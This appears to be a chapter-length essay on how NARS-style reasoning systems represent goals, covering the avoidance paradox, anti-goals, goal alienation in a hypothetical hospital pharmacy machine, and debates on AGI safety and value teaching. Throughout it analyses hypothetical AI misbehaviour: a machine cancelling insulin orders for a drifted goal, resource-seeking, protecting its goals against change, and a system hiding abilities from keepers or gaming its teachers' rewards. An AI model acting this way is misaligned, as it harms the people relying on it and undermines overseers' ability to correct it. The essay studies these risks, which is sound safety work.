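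This procedure compares different ways of reaching one goal. When deciding, it does not look up what the chosen operation would do to the machine's other goals. According to Wang and Hammer, if an action serves one goal and blocks another, the revision rule should pool the evidence for and against it, which may leave the action with too little support to pursue. But the machine has to have worked out the conflict first. If it has not yet connected cancelling a vaccine order with running out of vaccine, it has no evidence against cancelling the order.

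Some actions have no goal behind them. A new system has no beliefs about what its operations do, so OpenNARS for Applications sometimes executes one at random to see what follows, which its designers call motor babbling. In the decision code from OpenNARS (2020), the program picks from all its operations without checking whether its pick is undesirable. It drops the random choice only if its reasoning has found an operation whose desirability exceeds a second threshold. If a hospital gives its machine an operation for discarding stock, the machine will probably try it. When the program reaches a decision by reasoning, the same code prints the belief it relied on, that belief's truth-value and the resulting desirability. This log is useful to an overseer, but it can't include such a belief for a random action.

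### The avoidance paradox

A hospital also wants the machine to avoid some things, such as spoiled insulin. For years, NARS researchers commonly wrote "avoid G" as a goal for the absence of G. In July 2026, Xu showed that this convention can make a system take the action that causes the harm.

The example has a light, a button and an event called "hurt". The system starts with two beliefs and a goal:

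- When the light is on, hurt often follows pressing the button (0.7; 0.99).
- In general, no hurt usually follows pressing the button (0.9; 0.99).
- The goal is "no hurt" (1.0; 0.99).

A sensible agent would not press when the light is on, and would have no reason to press when it is off. But NARS applies the backward rule to the second belief. Pressing leads to no hurt, and no hurt is a goal, so pressing becomes a goal, with a desire-value of (0.9; 0.88) and a desirability of about 0.85. The system then presses the button when the light is off, although nothing in the belief suggests that it would be hurt if it didn't.

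When the light comes on, the first belief gives the system a reason not to press. This reason has a frequency of 0.7 and, after one deduction step, a confidence of 0.69, so the desirability of not pressing is about 0.64. The reason for pressing is still stronger, so the system presses. A person would give precedence to the belief about the light because it fits the situation more closely, but the calculation does not take that fit into account.

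A different formula would not have prevented this. Xu notes that Wang's book on the logic does not specify the functions for deriving goals, and that some earlier work multiplied the two confidences and left out the frequencies. Multiplying only the confidences gives 0.89 for pressing and 0.70 against. Combining the two sides with the revision rule still gives about 0.74 for pressing.

The same thing could happen in the pharmacy. Suppose the machine has the goal "no spoiled insulin", and believes that the insulin usually stays unspoiled after the refrigerator is opened, but that opening it during a power cut often spoils the stock. With the same numbers, the machine would keep opening the refrigerator, even during a power cut.

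### Anti-goals and prevention

Xu traces the fault to an ambiguity. Negating the goal "hurt" can mean that the absence of hurt leads to the desired state D, so the system should pursue anything that produces that absence. It can also mean that hurt leads away from D, so the system should avoid anything that produces hurt. People who wrote "no hurt" as a goal usually meant the second, but the inference rules applied the first. The logic could not express the second meaning, because D was virtual and nobody had defined its opposite.

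Xu defines the aversion-value of an event as the truth-value of "this event implies the opposite of D". An event entered with an aversion-value is an anti-goal, marked with an inverted exclamation mark. Aversion-values and desire-values use the same evidence with the positive and negative amounts swapped, so a desire-value of (0.2; 0.9) corresponds to an aversion-value of (0.8; 0.9). An event with neither positive nor negative evidence is neither a goal nor an anti-goal.

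The system needs a second form, even though the evidence is the same, because deduction draws no conclusion from a premise with a frequency of 0, as with the denial about eye drops. Entering "hurt" as a goal with a desire-value of (0.0; 0.9) would record that hurt is undesirable but give the system no reason against pressing. If "hurt" is instead an anti-goal with an aversion-value of (1.0; 0.9), the belief about the light makes pressing under the light an anti-goal at (0.7; 0.62). The belief that no hurt usually follows pressing no longer has any effect, because the absence of hurt is not a goal.

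Sometimes a system must act to avoid harm, such as by turning on its fan when it is about to overheat. For these cases Xu adds an operation on the system's own reasoning, called "prevent", which makes an anti-goal equivalent to a goal of preventing the event. The system can use that goal only if it has learned that some action prevents the event. To learn that the fan prevents overheating, it needs evidence that, in hot conditions, overheating follows when the fan is off but not when it is on. Opening the refrigerator doesn't count as preventing insulin from spoiling, because the insulin doesn't spoil when the door stays shut either.

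An anti-goal is still weaker than a ban. Suppose the hospital enters "cancel another department's order" as an anti-goal at (1.0; 0.9), which counts as nine units of evidence against cancelling. If the machine then finds separate reasons to cancel, each with a desire-value of (0.9; 0.73), five are enough to raise the pooled frequency above 0.5, and thirteen to raise the desirability above a threshold of 0.7. As with corrections to beliefs, entering the anti-goal with higher confidence would only increase the number of reasons needed.

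### A test with one button

Xu wrote a minimal program to check the new rules on four cases. Each run lasted 160 cycles. In the first 80, the program chose at random whether to press and learned from the results, and in the last 80 it acted on what it had inferred.

| Entered by the user | What pressing does when the light is on | Inferred | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: food | Brings food | Goal to press | Presses |
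| Anti-goal: hurt | Brings hurt | Anti-goal to press | Does not press |
| Anti-goal: hurt | Stops hurt that would otherwise come | Goal to press | Presses |
| Goal: food | Stops food that would otherwise come | Anti-goal to press | Does not press |

All four runs matched the theory's predictions. Xu also kept a score, adding a point for each food event and subtracting one for each hurt event. The score, which did not define the program's goals, kept rising in the two food cases. In the two hurt cases, it fell during the random phase and then stayed almost level.

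This shows that a program can run the rules and that their results go in the right direction in simple cases. It is weak evidence about how the rules would work in a machine with thousands of beliefs and dozens of goals, because the program had one button and a handful of terms, and Xu supplied the rule for recognising prevention. The beliefs in these examples have frequencies of 1.0, so none reproduces the conflict between 0.7 and 0.9 that caused the paradox. Xu reports no run with the old notation for comparison.

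The program also had to learn what causes losses by incurring them, and most came in the random phase. A program learning this way in a pharmacy would spoil stock unless someone entered the relevant beliefs beforehand.

Xu finds some outside support in a 2012 experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues. Their human participants learned to act for a reward, or to hold back to avoid punishment, more easily than they learned to hold back for a reward or act to avoid punishment. The two harder cases also take an extra step in Xu's design, because the program must first learn that pressing prevents something. The resemblance is suggestive, but the two accounts explain the pattern by very different mechanisms.

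### Readable mistakes

For anyone specifying values, the paradox is both encouraging and worrying. Once somebody writes out the two premises and the conclusion, a reader with no training in the logic can tell that the conclusion is silly. The repair is a change of notation and a few rules, and it requires no retraining.

But people who knew the logic well had used the convention for years, and Xu remarks that they seldom stated it explicitly. The convention also works in many cases. If someone writes "open the door" as a goal for the door not being closed, the system should pursue that absence, and it will behave as intended. The two readings lead to different behavior only when the system knows of an action that the absence merely happens to follow. People can find such a mistake in a readable store, but only if someone thinks to check that derivation.

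An overseer could check for this fault by asking, for each thing a system is meant to avoid, what the system would do when there is no threat of harm. Usually it should do nothing. Existing stores are harder to repair because a goal for "not closed" and a goal for "no hurt" have the same form, so someone has to find out which of them the author meant as an anti-goal.

### Goals in Soar and BDI agents

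Soar has no predefined structure for goals (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*), so the programmer chooses how to represent them. According to the Soar manual, a goal may be an explicit item in working memory or may exist only implicitly in the rules. The manual gives the example of a program that stacks three blocks into a tower. A single rule detects the finished tower and halts the program. Working memory contains only the blocks' current positions, not a description of the tower, so an overseer who searched it for the goal would not find it.

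Soar does have a fixed format for preferences between possible actions, called operators. Some rules propose operators, and others mark them as better or worse than one another, as best or worst, or as rejected. Penn State's *What PREFERENCES are* also lists marks for operators that must or must not be selected. These are categorical, unlike the weights on a NARS anti-goal, so they are closer to a real ban, although the same notes warn against using them in many cases. If the preferences don't determine a choice, Soar starts a separate process with its own goal to resolve the deadlock.

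Soar can also learn numbers that estimate the future reward of its operators. Similarly, ACT-R keeps its current goal in a small, readable store, but several rules may fit that goal, and *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how ACT-R chooses between them by learned utility. In either system, someone could read the goal correctly and still not know which action it would lead to.

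Goals are usually more explicit in BDI agents. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) defines a goal as a list of requirements with a value attached. Running a hospital requires medics, water and medicines and is worth 25, while organising a survivors' camp requires a secure area and shelter and is worth 18. The formal model represents norms separately, so a designer does not have to encode a rule of conduct as another goal.

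Many BDI languages also distinguish types of goal. Active Components' programming tutorial *Using Goals* separates goals to achieve a state from goals to maintain one, such as keeping a nuclear reactor below a temperature limit. The tutorial's agent acts when the temperature exceeds the limit. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) calls this a reactive maintenance goal and contrasts it with a proactive one, under which the agent tries to avoid exceeding the limit at all. "Keep the refrigerator cold" could describe either, and the difference matters if the refrigerator holds insulin, which heat can damage.

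In Soar, a goal's name may be the only thing that distinguishes a goal to achieve from a goal to maintain. Marinier mentions in *General guidance* that some programmers write "achieve-face-left" or "maintain-face-left" because "face-left" alone could mean either. The prefix helps people reading the program, but programmers still have to write rules that match it.

A goal can describe a result to achieve or actions to perform. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* calls these goals-to-be and goals-to-do. It found that the agent languages of its time offered only goals-to-do, and introduced a new language, GOAL, intended to provide goals-to-be. If the pharmacy machine's goal is "send an order, then unpack the delivery", an overseer can see what the machine will do but not why. The machine can also complete both steps and still have no insulin, and nothing in the goal would show that it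 had failed.

### Explicit goals and reward

A reinforcement learning program chooses between actions by the total reward it expects from each. Xu points out that a negative reward does not work like an anti-goal, because the program still takes the least bad action when every expected total is negative. Given actions worth −2, −5 and −9, it takes the first, even if the designer meant all negative numbers as warnings to stay away. NARS takes an action only if that action has enough support of its own, and otherwise does nothing. When Hammer compared OpenNARS for Applications with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the Q-learner needed an extra action called "nothing" to make the comparison fair.

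A designer can partly close the gap by adding an option to do nothing. If that option is worth 0, the program will prefer it to an action worth −2. But doing nothing can cause harm. If a refrigerator has failed and all its stock will spoil, moving half of it to a warm shelf may be the least bad choice and the right one. A NARS machine would do that only if it had learned that moving stock prevents spoilage, which is the kind of belief that took the most learning in Xu's test. Xu leaves a systematic comparison of the two approaches to later research.

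Wang and Hammer object to reward on broader grounds. A general-purpose system has several goals that conflict and change, and they doubt that anyone can define one function that scores every future situation against all of them. In their view, the usual models assume that such a function exists and leave the practitioner to find it. But having to write a reward function for the pharmacy is useful because it forces someone to decide in advance how many late deliveries are as bad as one spoiled batch of insulin. With NARS, the hospital can skip that decision, and the machine makes it case by case, from the goals it has considered so far.

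Explicit goals have a clearer advantage when people change what they want. A Q-learner stores values for how good each action is for one particular reward, so it has to relearn them when the goal changes. OpenNARS for Applications stores beliefs about what each action leads to, which don't depend on the goal. If the hospital replaced "keep 40 vials of insulin" with "keep 20", the machine could still use what it knew about suppliers and delivery times. Hammer argues for this advantage but did not test it in the comparison with Q-learning, where the goal stayed the same throughout each experiment.

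## Why derived goals drift away from the goals people set

A hospital might give the pharmacy machine five goals. After a day's work the machine would have many more, because a goal such as keeping insulin in stock takes several steps, and in NARS each step can become a goal too. The goals people enter are called original goals, and the ones the system produces are called derived goals. A derived goal can remain after its purpose is gone, and it can come to work against the goal it came from.

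### How a means becomes an end

Wang calls this drift goal alienation. *The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's online book, describes how it happens. The system has a goal, believes that something else would help to achieve it, and adopts that as a child goal. Later, the child goal becomes an end in itself, and achieving it does little for the parent goal or even prevents the system from achieving the parent goal.

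In a conventional program, a subroutine runs on behalf of the routine that called it and lasts no longer than that routine. Derived goals in NARS are more independent. Wang's paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, in Bach, Goertzel and Iklé's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), explains that the system pursues a candidate goal alongside its parent goal once the candidate has enough support and the system believes it can achieve it. The two then compete for processing time like any other pair of goals.

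One reason for this design is that a system short of time and memory can't keep a record of every derivation and consult it whenever it works on a goal. Wang also thinks it is often useful to keep a child goal after its parent has become inactive, since other goals may need it or the parent may become active again. The system also can't reliably tell which child goals are still worth pursuing just from what has happened to their parents.

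A permanent tie would not solve the problem anyway, because it rests on a belief that may be wrong. The machine may believe that free refrigerator space leads to insulin being in stock, but that belief summarises past deliveries and may not hold for the next one. Wang concludes that harmless original goals can have harmful results even if every other goal derives from them, and uses this to object to proposals that rely on a few well-chosen "super goals", such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

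Designers could let a system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with the original ones. Wang accepts that this is possible but says the result would be a conventional computer with no intelligence: "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together." This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee, but a weaker one against precautions that take less computation. A machine that can't check every derivation might still check the few that lead to throwing stock away.

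In *Pei Wang: Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, an online discussion of the 2012 paper, one reader asked whether Wang considered inconsistent goals unavoidable or desirable. Wang's book suggests both. It credits goal alienation with people's enjoyment of art and games, and with the achievements of those who love their work for its own sake. These qualities would probably be less useful to a hospital buying a machine for its stockroom.

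### Four requests and a full refrigerator

Suppose the hospital asks the machine for insulin on Monday, flu vaccine on Tuesday, the new eye drops on Wednesday and a refrigerated antibiotic on Thursday. Each request is a separate original goal at (1.0; 0.9). For each product, the machine also has a separate belief, at (0.9; 0.5), that free space in the refrigerator leads to having that product in stock.

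Xu reports that some earlier NARS work calculated a derived desire by multiplying the two frequencies together and the two confidences together. By that method, each request gives "free space in the refrigerator" a desire-value of (0.9; 0.45), which is about 0.82 units of evidence. The revision rule can pool these desires because they rest on distinct bodies of evidence, which is a requirement in the Temple University notes *NARS as an AGI*. Deriving the same desire four times from Monday's request would not count as distinct evidence.

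| Derivations | Units of evidence | Desire-value | Expected desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | (0.9; 0.45) | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.64 | (0.9; 0.62) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.45 | (0.9; 0.71) | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3.27 | (0.9; 0.77) | 0.81 |

If the threshold is 0.8, free space becomes an active goal on Thursday. By Friday all four products have arrived and filled the refrigerator. This satisfies the original goals but not the derived one, because no space is left. The revision rule does not remove a desire's support when the goals it came from are achieved, so the desirability of free space stays at 0.81. If the machine also believes that cancelling deliveries frees up space, it has a reason to cancel next week's insulin.

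The example depends on its settings. Under the standard deduction formula, which Xu recommends for deriving goals, each derivation has a confidence of only 0.41, and the goal becomes active on the fifth derivation. Xu also notes that evidence about an event is valid only for a certain time. If a program had discounted Monday's desire by the time Thursday came, the goal might never reach the threshold. Even if the goal did reach it, its priority would decay, and the machine might forget the goal before acting on it.

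Opposing evidence can also stop the process. If the machine derived in time that free space would now harm one of its goals, with a desire-value of (0.0; 0.45), the desirability would fall back to 0.68. After twenty derivations in favour, it would take three such opposing derivations to bring it below 0.8.

Wang's group expects that, over a very long lifetime, a NARS may acquire entirely new sets of goals and no longer desire the ones it started with. The 2012 paper adds that when a system's experience is complicated enough and not fully controlled by a tutor, some of its goals can fairly be attributed only to the system. Wang still holds designers and users responsible for the goals they enter. If the machine cancelled the insulin, the hospital would therefore be responsible for the goal "insulin in stock", but no one would clearly be responsible for "free space".

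### The psychology behind the idea

Wang traces the first stage of goal alienation to the psychologist Gordon Allport. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Allport argued against theories that explain every adult motive by a few basic instincts. One of his examples is a sailor who learned to love the sea while earning a living. Now a wealthy banker, he no longer needs the wages but still longs for the sea. Allport held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional."

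Allport also described a harmful case. A businessman who is already financially secure carries on with his plans until he ruins his health, and sometimes ends up poor again. The plans began as a way to make money but now cost him money. This closely resembles the machine that cancels insulin to keep space for it.

The evidence in Allport's paper ranges from everyday observation to animal experiments. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept performing it when they were full. Others kept taking a long path for a time after learning a shorter one. Such findings make it plausible that people and animals can keep pursuing a means after the goal it served is gone. They can't establish that every system with limited resources has to work this way. Wang bases the case for NARS on how the program handles goals, and uses psychology as a precedent.

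Allport also limited the principle. The psychologist William McDougall had asked why well-practised skills such as walking and dressing don't become passions, and Allport replied that a skill drives behaviour only while it is still imperfect. NARS does something slightly similar when it lowers a task's priority each time it makes progress on it. But the support for a derived goal comes from evidence, whether or not the system has mastered the activity, and in the refrigerator example that support remains after the goal has served its purpose.

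### The exchange between Wang and Muehlhauser

If goals change with experience, designers may not be able to make a system safe by choosing its goals carefully. Muehlhauser and Wang debated this in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He wanted safety research to speed up and work on capabilities to slow down, so that the first AI to surpass people would be safe.

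Wang argued that whatever goals designers give an adaptive system, it will derive others that do not follow logically from them, and that designers could control the outcome only by controlling everything the system experiences. Wang therefore expected safety to come mainly from educating the system, and compared demanding a safe design to asking parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

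Wang also objected that people do not agree on what an AI's goals should be, and that a system with the right goals can still do damage out of ignorance in a new situation. Both objections would apply even if goals never changed.

Muehlhauser agreed that a system's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means, would adapt to experience. But he argued that an advanced system would have reason to protect its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom in support. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He restricts the argument to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely.

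Muehlhauser took the example of a superintelligent machine with a single final goal, finishing the video game Super Mario Bros in half an hour or less. He concluded from Bostrom's argument that people can be fairly sure it will succeed, even if they can't foresee its moves. The danger is that nobody knows how to specify a final goal that captures what people want.

The exchange ended without agreement. Wang could not get Bostrom's paper when the subject first came up, and guessed that it made extra assumptions. On 20 April Wang wrote that both positions were clear and that trying to convince each other would be a poor use of time. One reader then used Wang's argument to suggest that perhaps nobody should build an AGI, if doing so is like bringing up a child but with even less certainty about the result. Another replied that most children grow up to be average people, which prompted the question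 of how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be.

### Whether a NARS has final goals

Original goals are the closest thing NARS has to final goals. Bostrom's argument requires an agent that judges possible futures by its final goals, but original goals don't play that role in NARS. The system has no general way to restrict their content, so they may conflict from the start. According to Wang's book, the goals that dominate the system at a given moment need not be original ones. NARS can also forget original goals if they have low priority, as it can any other item.

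The virtual state D, which defines what a desire-value means, looks more promising as a final goal, but it has no fixed content for the system to protect. D has the formal role of a final goal because, in the idealised logic that Xu starts from, nothing in the system's knowledge follows from D. The system therefore wants other things for the sake of D and never wants D for the sake of anything else. But Xu defines D as a summary of the system's current goals, so D changes when they do.

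Some of Bostrom's argument still applies. Wang accepts that such systems will probably derive goals such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. A NARS could also learn that it achieves a goal more often when it keeps that goal in memory, and the ordinary backward rule would then derive a goal of keeping it. But this derived goal would have to compete for attention like all the others. Experience hardly changes the memory-control routines, so a machine could strongly desire to keep an original goal and still lose it. Designers might instead supply goals about goals from the start, as Goertzel (2024) proposes in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*.

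One of several exceptions Bostrom lists comes close to describing AIKR. An agent has reason to discard part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. Bostrom, who is mostly concerned with superintelligent agents, treats this as a special case, but it is normal for a system that is always short of memory. It should worry an overseer that NARS, unlike Bostrom's agent, can lose a goal without weighing the loss. It can lose a goal about refrigerator failure in the same way as it loses beliefs about it, simply because the refrigerator has worked well for years.

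Wang is right that nothing in NARS as designed ensures that the original goals will last. The wider claim that designed safety is impossible needs qualifying. In the dialogue, Wang rules out guaranteed safety but says people should always try to make systems safer. Designers choose the threshold, the speed of forgetting and how much of a goal's history to keep, and all of these affect how easily goals drift. Wang's argument also does not refute Muehlhauser's case for doing safety research first, because if the goals of such systems are hard to control, that could equally be a reason to go slowly.

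### Whether it maximises anything

Unlike the machine Muehlhauser assumes in his prediction about Super Mario Bros, which directs everything it does at one goal, NARS divides its processing among its goals and settles for solutions that are good enough. Even when OpenNARS for Applications picks the most desirable operation, it compares options for only one goal at a time. If somebody gave a NARS the goal of finishing the game, whether it finished would depend on what other goals it had by then and how much processing they took.

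The system's behaviour could still be described as maximising a single quantity. Wang's 2012 paper allows that all the goals could be combined mathematically into one, much as physicists combine several forces into a resultant. But this combined goal would change from moment to moment, so it would describe what the system had just done without helping much to predict what it would do next month. Muehlhauser wanted to use final goals to make such predictions.

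A system that doesn't maximise any one thing is harder to predict, but it may also be less single-minded. Wang uses this point to answer the fear that nearly any advanced AI will try to gather resources without limit. Wang writes that everyone has goals that would be dangerous if pursued above all else, but that other goals usually restrain them. Preventing such goals from forming is unrealistic, so the aim should be to stop any of them from becoming dominant.

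The refrigerator example suggests that this will be difficult. Free space became an active goal because four different requests supported it, whereas only one would have supported phoning the vaccine supplier. Under the revision rule, the derived goals that gain support fastest are those that help with almost everything, such as space, money or access to equipment. Bostrom likewise expects many kinds of agents to seek resources because resources are useful for most final goals. In NARS, resources can also become ends in themselves. Conflicting goals would supply evidence against a derived goal, and Wang says the system penalises "exhausting and deviating" goals, but Wang's account sets no limit on how dominant a goal can become.

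### The trouble with fixing goals in place

Herd, Read and colleagues argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that the obvious remedy, stopping derived goals from becoming independent, would make another problem worse. They distinguish motivation drift, a change in what a system wants, from representation drift, a change in how it understands the world, which can alter what an unchanged goal leads it to do. For example, a system that comes to count cows as pets would extend to cows whatever protection it had been told to give pets.

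Designers can prevent motivation drift by hard-wiring the goals and having the system work out, each time, whether an action serves them. But the system's behavior then depends on how it interprets those few goals, and its interpretation shifts as it learns. Herd and colleagues think people are partly protected from this because they come to value derived goals for their own sake, which is also what makes their motives drift. They give the example of a Christian who began helping the poor to follow God's word and still believes in doing so after losing faith in God.

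Goal alienation could protect the pharmacy machine in the same way. Suppose it derived "keep vials below 8 degrees" from "keep insulin usable", and later learned something that led it to misjudge what "usable" means. An independent temperature goal would still protect the insulin. But the same mechanism also leads the machine to keep the refrigerator empty, so a designer could not remove that behaviour without losing the protection. Herd and colleagues present this as a dilemma and do not claim to resolve it. Their argument is purely theoretical, and they lean towards human-like motivation partly because they think most people, given great power, would be fairly benevolent.

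They do suggest a compromise for a related problem, in which a system tampers with its own motives. The system could choose its lines of thought by quick, learned estimates, but would have to predict the consequences in full before it acted. In a NARS, this might mean letting derived goals guide reasoning freely, but requiring the system to derive any operation that is hard to undo afresh from a current original goal before carrying it out. Before cancelling the insulin, the machine would have to connect doing so with something the hospital had asked for. This would take more processing time, and it would fail if the original goal had been lost or the beliefs were wrong, but the system would not need to remember where every goal came from.

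Minai (2025) argues in the position paper *Bounded Alignment* that people should expect less than complete alignment. Any agent able to handle open-ended tasks needs autonomy, goals of its own and lifelong learning, and Minai argues that these make complete alignment impossible even in principle. Good behaviour built in at the start could disappear over time, either because the agent deliberately removes it or because it is diluted. Dilution describes well what happens to five original goals when the store later holds five hundred derived ones.

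Minai proposes aiming for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. This is a reasonable general attitude and fits Wang's view closely. It is hard to apply to a pharmacy, because Minai does not say how often "almost always" is. A machine that cancels the insulin once in ten thousand decisions might meet the standard and still be unacceptable to the hospital. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because a hospital can copy a machine, and the same drifted goals could then end up in every stockroom it runs.

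### What an overseer can see and repair

An explicit store helps here. A technician could list the active goals on the first day and again a year later, and "free space in the refrigerator" would appear on the second list as a readable statement with a desirability of 0.81. Once someone has found it, a single entry at (0.0; 0.9) would lower its desirability to 0.26.

That correction might be too strong. The next time the machine really needed room for a vaccine delivery, it would take another 88 derivations like the earlier ones to bring the goal of freeing space back above the threshold. The technician would do better to enter a weaker denial, or to delete the goal and let the machine derive it again when necessary.

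Re-entering an original goal is also simple and gives the goal new priority, but it doesn't weaken the goals derived from it. If the hospital entered "insulin in stock" again and the machine had new evidence that free space helps, the machine would derive the free-space goal a fifth time, and that goal would rise to 0.82.

Finding out why the machine has the goal of free space is harder, because the stamps that list the inputs behind each item have a maximum length. Stamps are also limited in *narust-158*, a version of NARS adapted from the OpenNARS code. If the machine had derived each of its four beliefs about refrigerator space from ten inputs, the full stamp would need 44 entries, including the four requests, so Hahm's limit of 30 would leave out at least 14. Even a complete stamp lists only the inputs that contributed, not which goal led to which.

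The hospital could avoid this problem by copying every derivation to a separate disk as it happens. AIKR limits what the machine can store and consult while it works, and those limits don't apply to a log kept outside it. A technician could see from the log that the free-space goal came from four requests, all since satisfied. The technician still wouldn't know whether the goal was now harmful, because it may be useful to other goals even after its parent goals are gone, which is one of Wang's reasons for keeping such goals.

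Nobody appears to have published a measurement of goal drift in a running NARS, so how often it happens is unknown. Xu's and Hammer's tests could not have detected it, because the goal stayed the same throughout each run. A useful test would give a system a fixed set of original goals, run it for a long time in a changing environment, and count how many of its actions served derived goals that no longer helped with any original one. Comparing runs with different thresholds and speeds of forgetting would show whether designers can slow the drift, and how much ability the system loses when they do.

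## Teaching values through experience and instruction

If experience can move a machine's goals away from the ones people entered, whoever controls its early experience has some influence over what those goals become. NARS uses the same inference rules and memory routines whatever its goals are, so Wang calls its core morally neutral and proposes making it safe through its experience. *A General Theory of Intelligence* concludes that to control a system's behaviour "means to control its experience", and that people will have to teach a machine to be friendly because they can't design it to be.

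### A school for NARS

In Wang's plan, programmers first write the system's core and attach the operations it can perform, such as placing an order. Its memory can start empty or preloaded. Next, during education time, people give the system prepared material or let it interact only with a tutor, which may be a person or another computer. During exploration time, the system learns from experience in its real environment. The two periods can overlap. For example, a hospital might load its storage rules, have a pharmacist supervise the system in a simulated stockroom for a month, and only then connect it to real suppliers.

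Wang would give the system goals in the spirit of Asimov's Three Laws, along with many detailed regulations, though such goals guarantee nothing. The system could read textbooks once it had learned a human language, and software could convert databases and spreadsheets into Narsese. But loading facts in bulk is not enough. According to the shorter version of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a good memory also contains the relative priorities of beliefs and the questions and goals that make them useful. For example, drills with simulated refrigerator alarms would give the pharmacy machine's belief about those alarms a history of use, so NARS would select that belief more often.

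*NARS in the Future*, a chapter of Wang's book *Rigid Flexibility*, explains that, unlike most neural networks, NARS cannot be trained to "converge" on fixed behaviours, so its tutors will influence it without completely controlling it. Wang thinks a system whose experience people could fully control would not be fully intelligent.

Suppose the hospital teaches the machine in twenty separate lessons, each at default strength, that cancelling another department's order is undesirable. The lessons add up to 180 units of evidence against cancelling, compared with nine from a single entry. If the machine later finds reasons to cancel, each with a desire-value of (0.9; 0.73), it will take 84 of them to raise the pooled frequency above 0.5, instead of five. That is a long delay, but the machine can keep accumulating such reasons after the lessons have stopped.

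In his 2022 lecture slides, Wang puts less weight on education alone than the online book does, which calls education the key to safety. He expects design, configuration, education, socialisation and evolution together to handle the moral problems of NARS.

### What approval does to a goal

Wang treats education as a special case of socialisation, the process by which a system adapts to a group it communicates with. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, members of a group encourage goals that suit them and discourage goals that don't, so a system must adjust its own goals to stay in the group. It also picks up new goals from the roles it fills and learns moral rules along with other social knowledge.

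In NARS, this adjustment would have to work through the ordinary rules for goals. Suppose the machine cancels a ward's order and a nurse complains. The complaint counts against cancelling only if the machine believes that complaints hinder one of its goals, for instance because annoyed staff stop reporting the ward's stock levels. If the machine could read the stock levels from a sensor instead, the complaint might make no difference. Social pressure would therefore work best on a machine that needs people's cooperation.

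The system can also overrule moral beliefs that it learned this way. In Wang's design, it pools common knowledge with its own experience, and if its own opinion has high confidence, it keeps that opinion and rejects the common one. This makes communication and cooperation harder. Such independence would be useful if all the pharmacists were wrong about a drug, but dangerous if the common opinion were that nobody should cancel another department's orders.

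### Starting with a baby

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, defend education against people who want theoretical guarantees before anyone builds an AGI. They repeat Wang's point to Muehlhauser that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that keeps adapting, but add that such a system would start out knowing almost nothing. They argue that a system at the level of a baby could not win over its keepers or hide its abilities, as critics of confining or resetting an AI fear a superior intelligence could. Its keepers could watch for rapid self-improvement or attempts to gather resources, and let it develop only as far as they felt comfortable.

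Meanwhile, Bieger and colleagues would teach the AI peaceful ways to achieve its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. They add that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it lacks and has had no training in. That is doubtful for OpenNARS for Applications, which sometimes tries its operations at random to find out what they do.

The paper is a short argument and reports no experiment. It is persuasive about the early stage, when mistakes do little harm. For the later stages, it relies on the premise that no single step takes a system from harmless to threatening, which would leave people time to intervene. They would still have to recognise when to intervene, and by then the system might be able to hide its abilities.

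### Goertzel's two theses

Goertzel, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), tries to specify when teaching would work. The Value Learning Thesis, in a version published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets these conditions:

- The system's general intelligence grows from below the human level to the human level over a period of time.
- During that period, people teach it some variety of human values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, in its real dealings with them as well as in the abstract.
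- It has little computing power beyond the minimum it needs to do what its teachers ask.

Goertzel thinks that a system meeting these conditions will very likely act on human values in earnest.

The argument depends mostly on the limit on computing power. Human values are a complicated network of judgements, and Goertzel argues that a learner with few resources could much more easily adopt them than fake them. People find it hard to keep up a complicated set of lies, and those who immerse themselves in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely. Goertzel also suggests that mirror neurons save the brain effort by letting it use some of the same machinery to be itself and to simulate other people.

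AIKR makes this condition seem natural, since a NARS is always short of resources. But Goertzel's argument compares only two possibilities. The system could instead learn what its teachers happen to reward, which may take fewer resources than either. The pharmacy machine might learn never to cancel an order that a pharmacist is likely to ask about. During lessons, this would look the same as respect for other departments, and the machine wouldn't have to keep up a deception. The condition could also stop holding when the hospital buys a faster computer. Goertzel accepts that the thesis may be truer of some architectures than others, and calls both theses "far from definitively proven".

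The Value Evolution Thesis concerns an AGI that already has human values, including the view that a mind does not depend on the material it runs on. This AGI improves itself cautiously, studying each change beforehand and reversing the bad ones. Goertzel predicts that the range of minds it could become will closely resemble the range that people with the same values would reach by upgrading their brains with similar care.

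Goertzel expects both processes to produce values radically different from today's, and accepts this because human values have always changed. Small initial differences between the AGI and the people might also grow until the two had little in common, though Goertzel suspects that two groups of people would diverge in the same way. Even if the thesis is true, a hospital could not be sure that its rules about insulin would survive an upgrade.

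Goertzel doesn't expect written goals to replace teaching. Writing about OpenCog for IEET, Goertzel explains that the few words used to state its top-level goals only approximate the human cultural concepts they stand for. The goals guide the system in a general direction, unlike a thermostat's setting, which controls the thermostat precisely.

### Robots that take instruction

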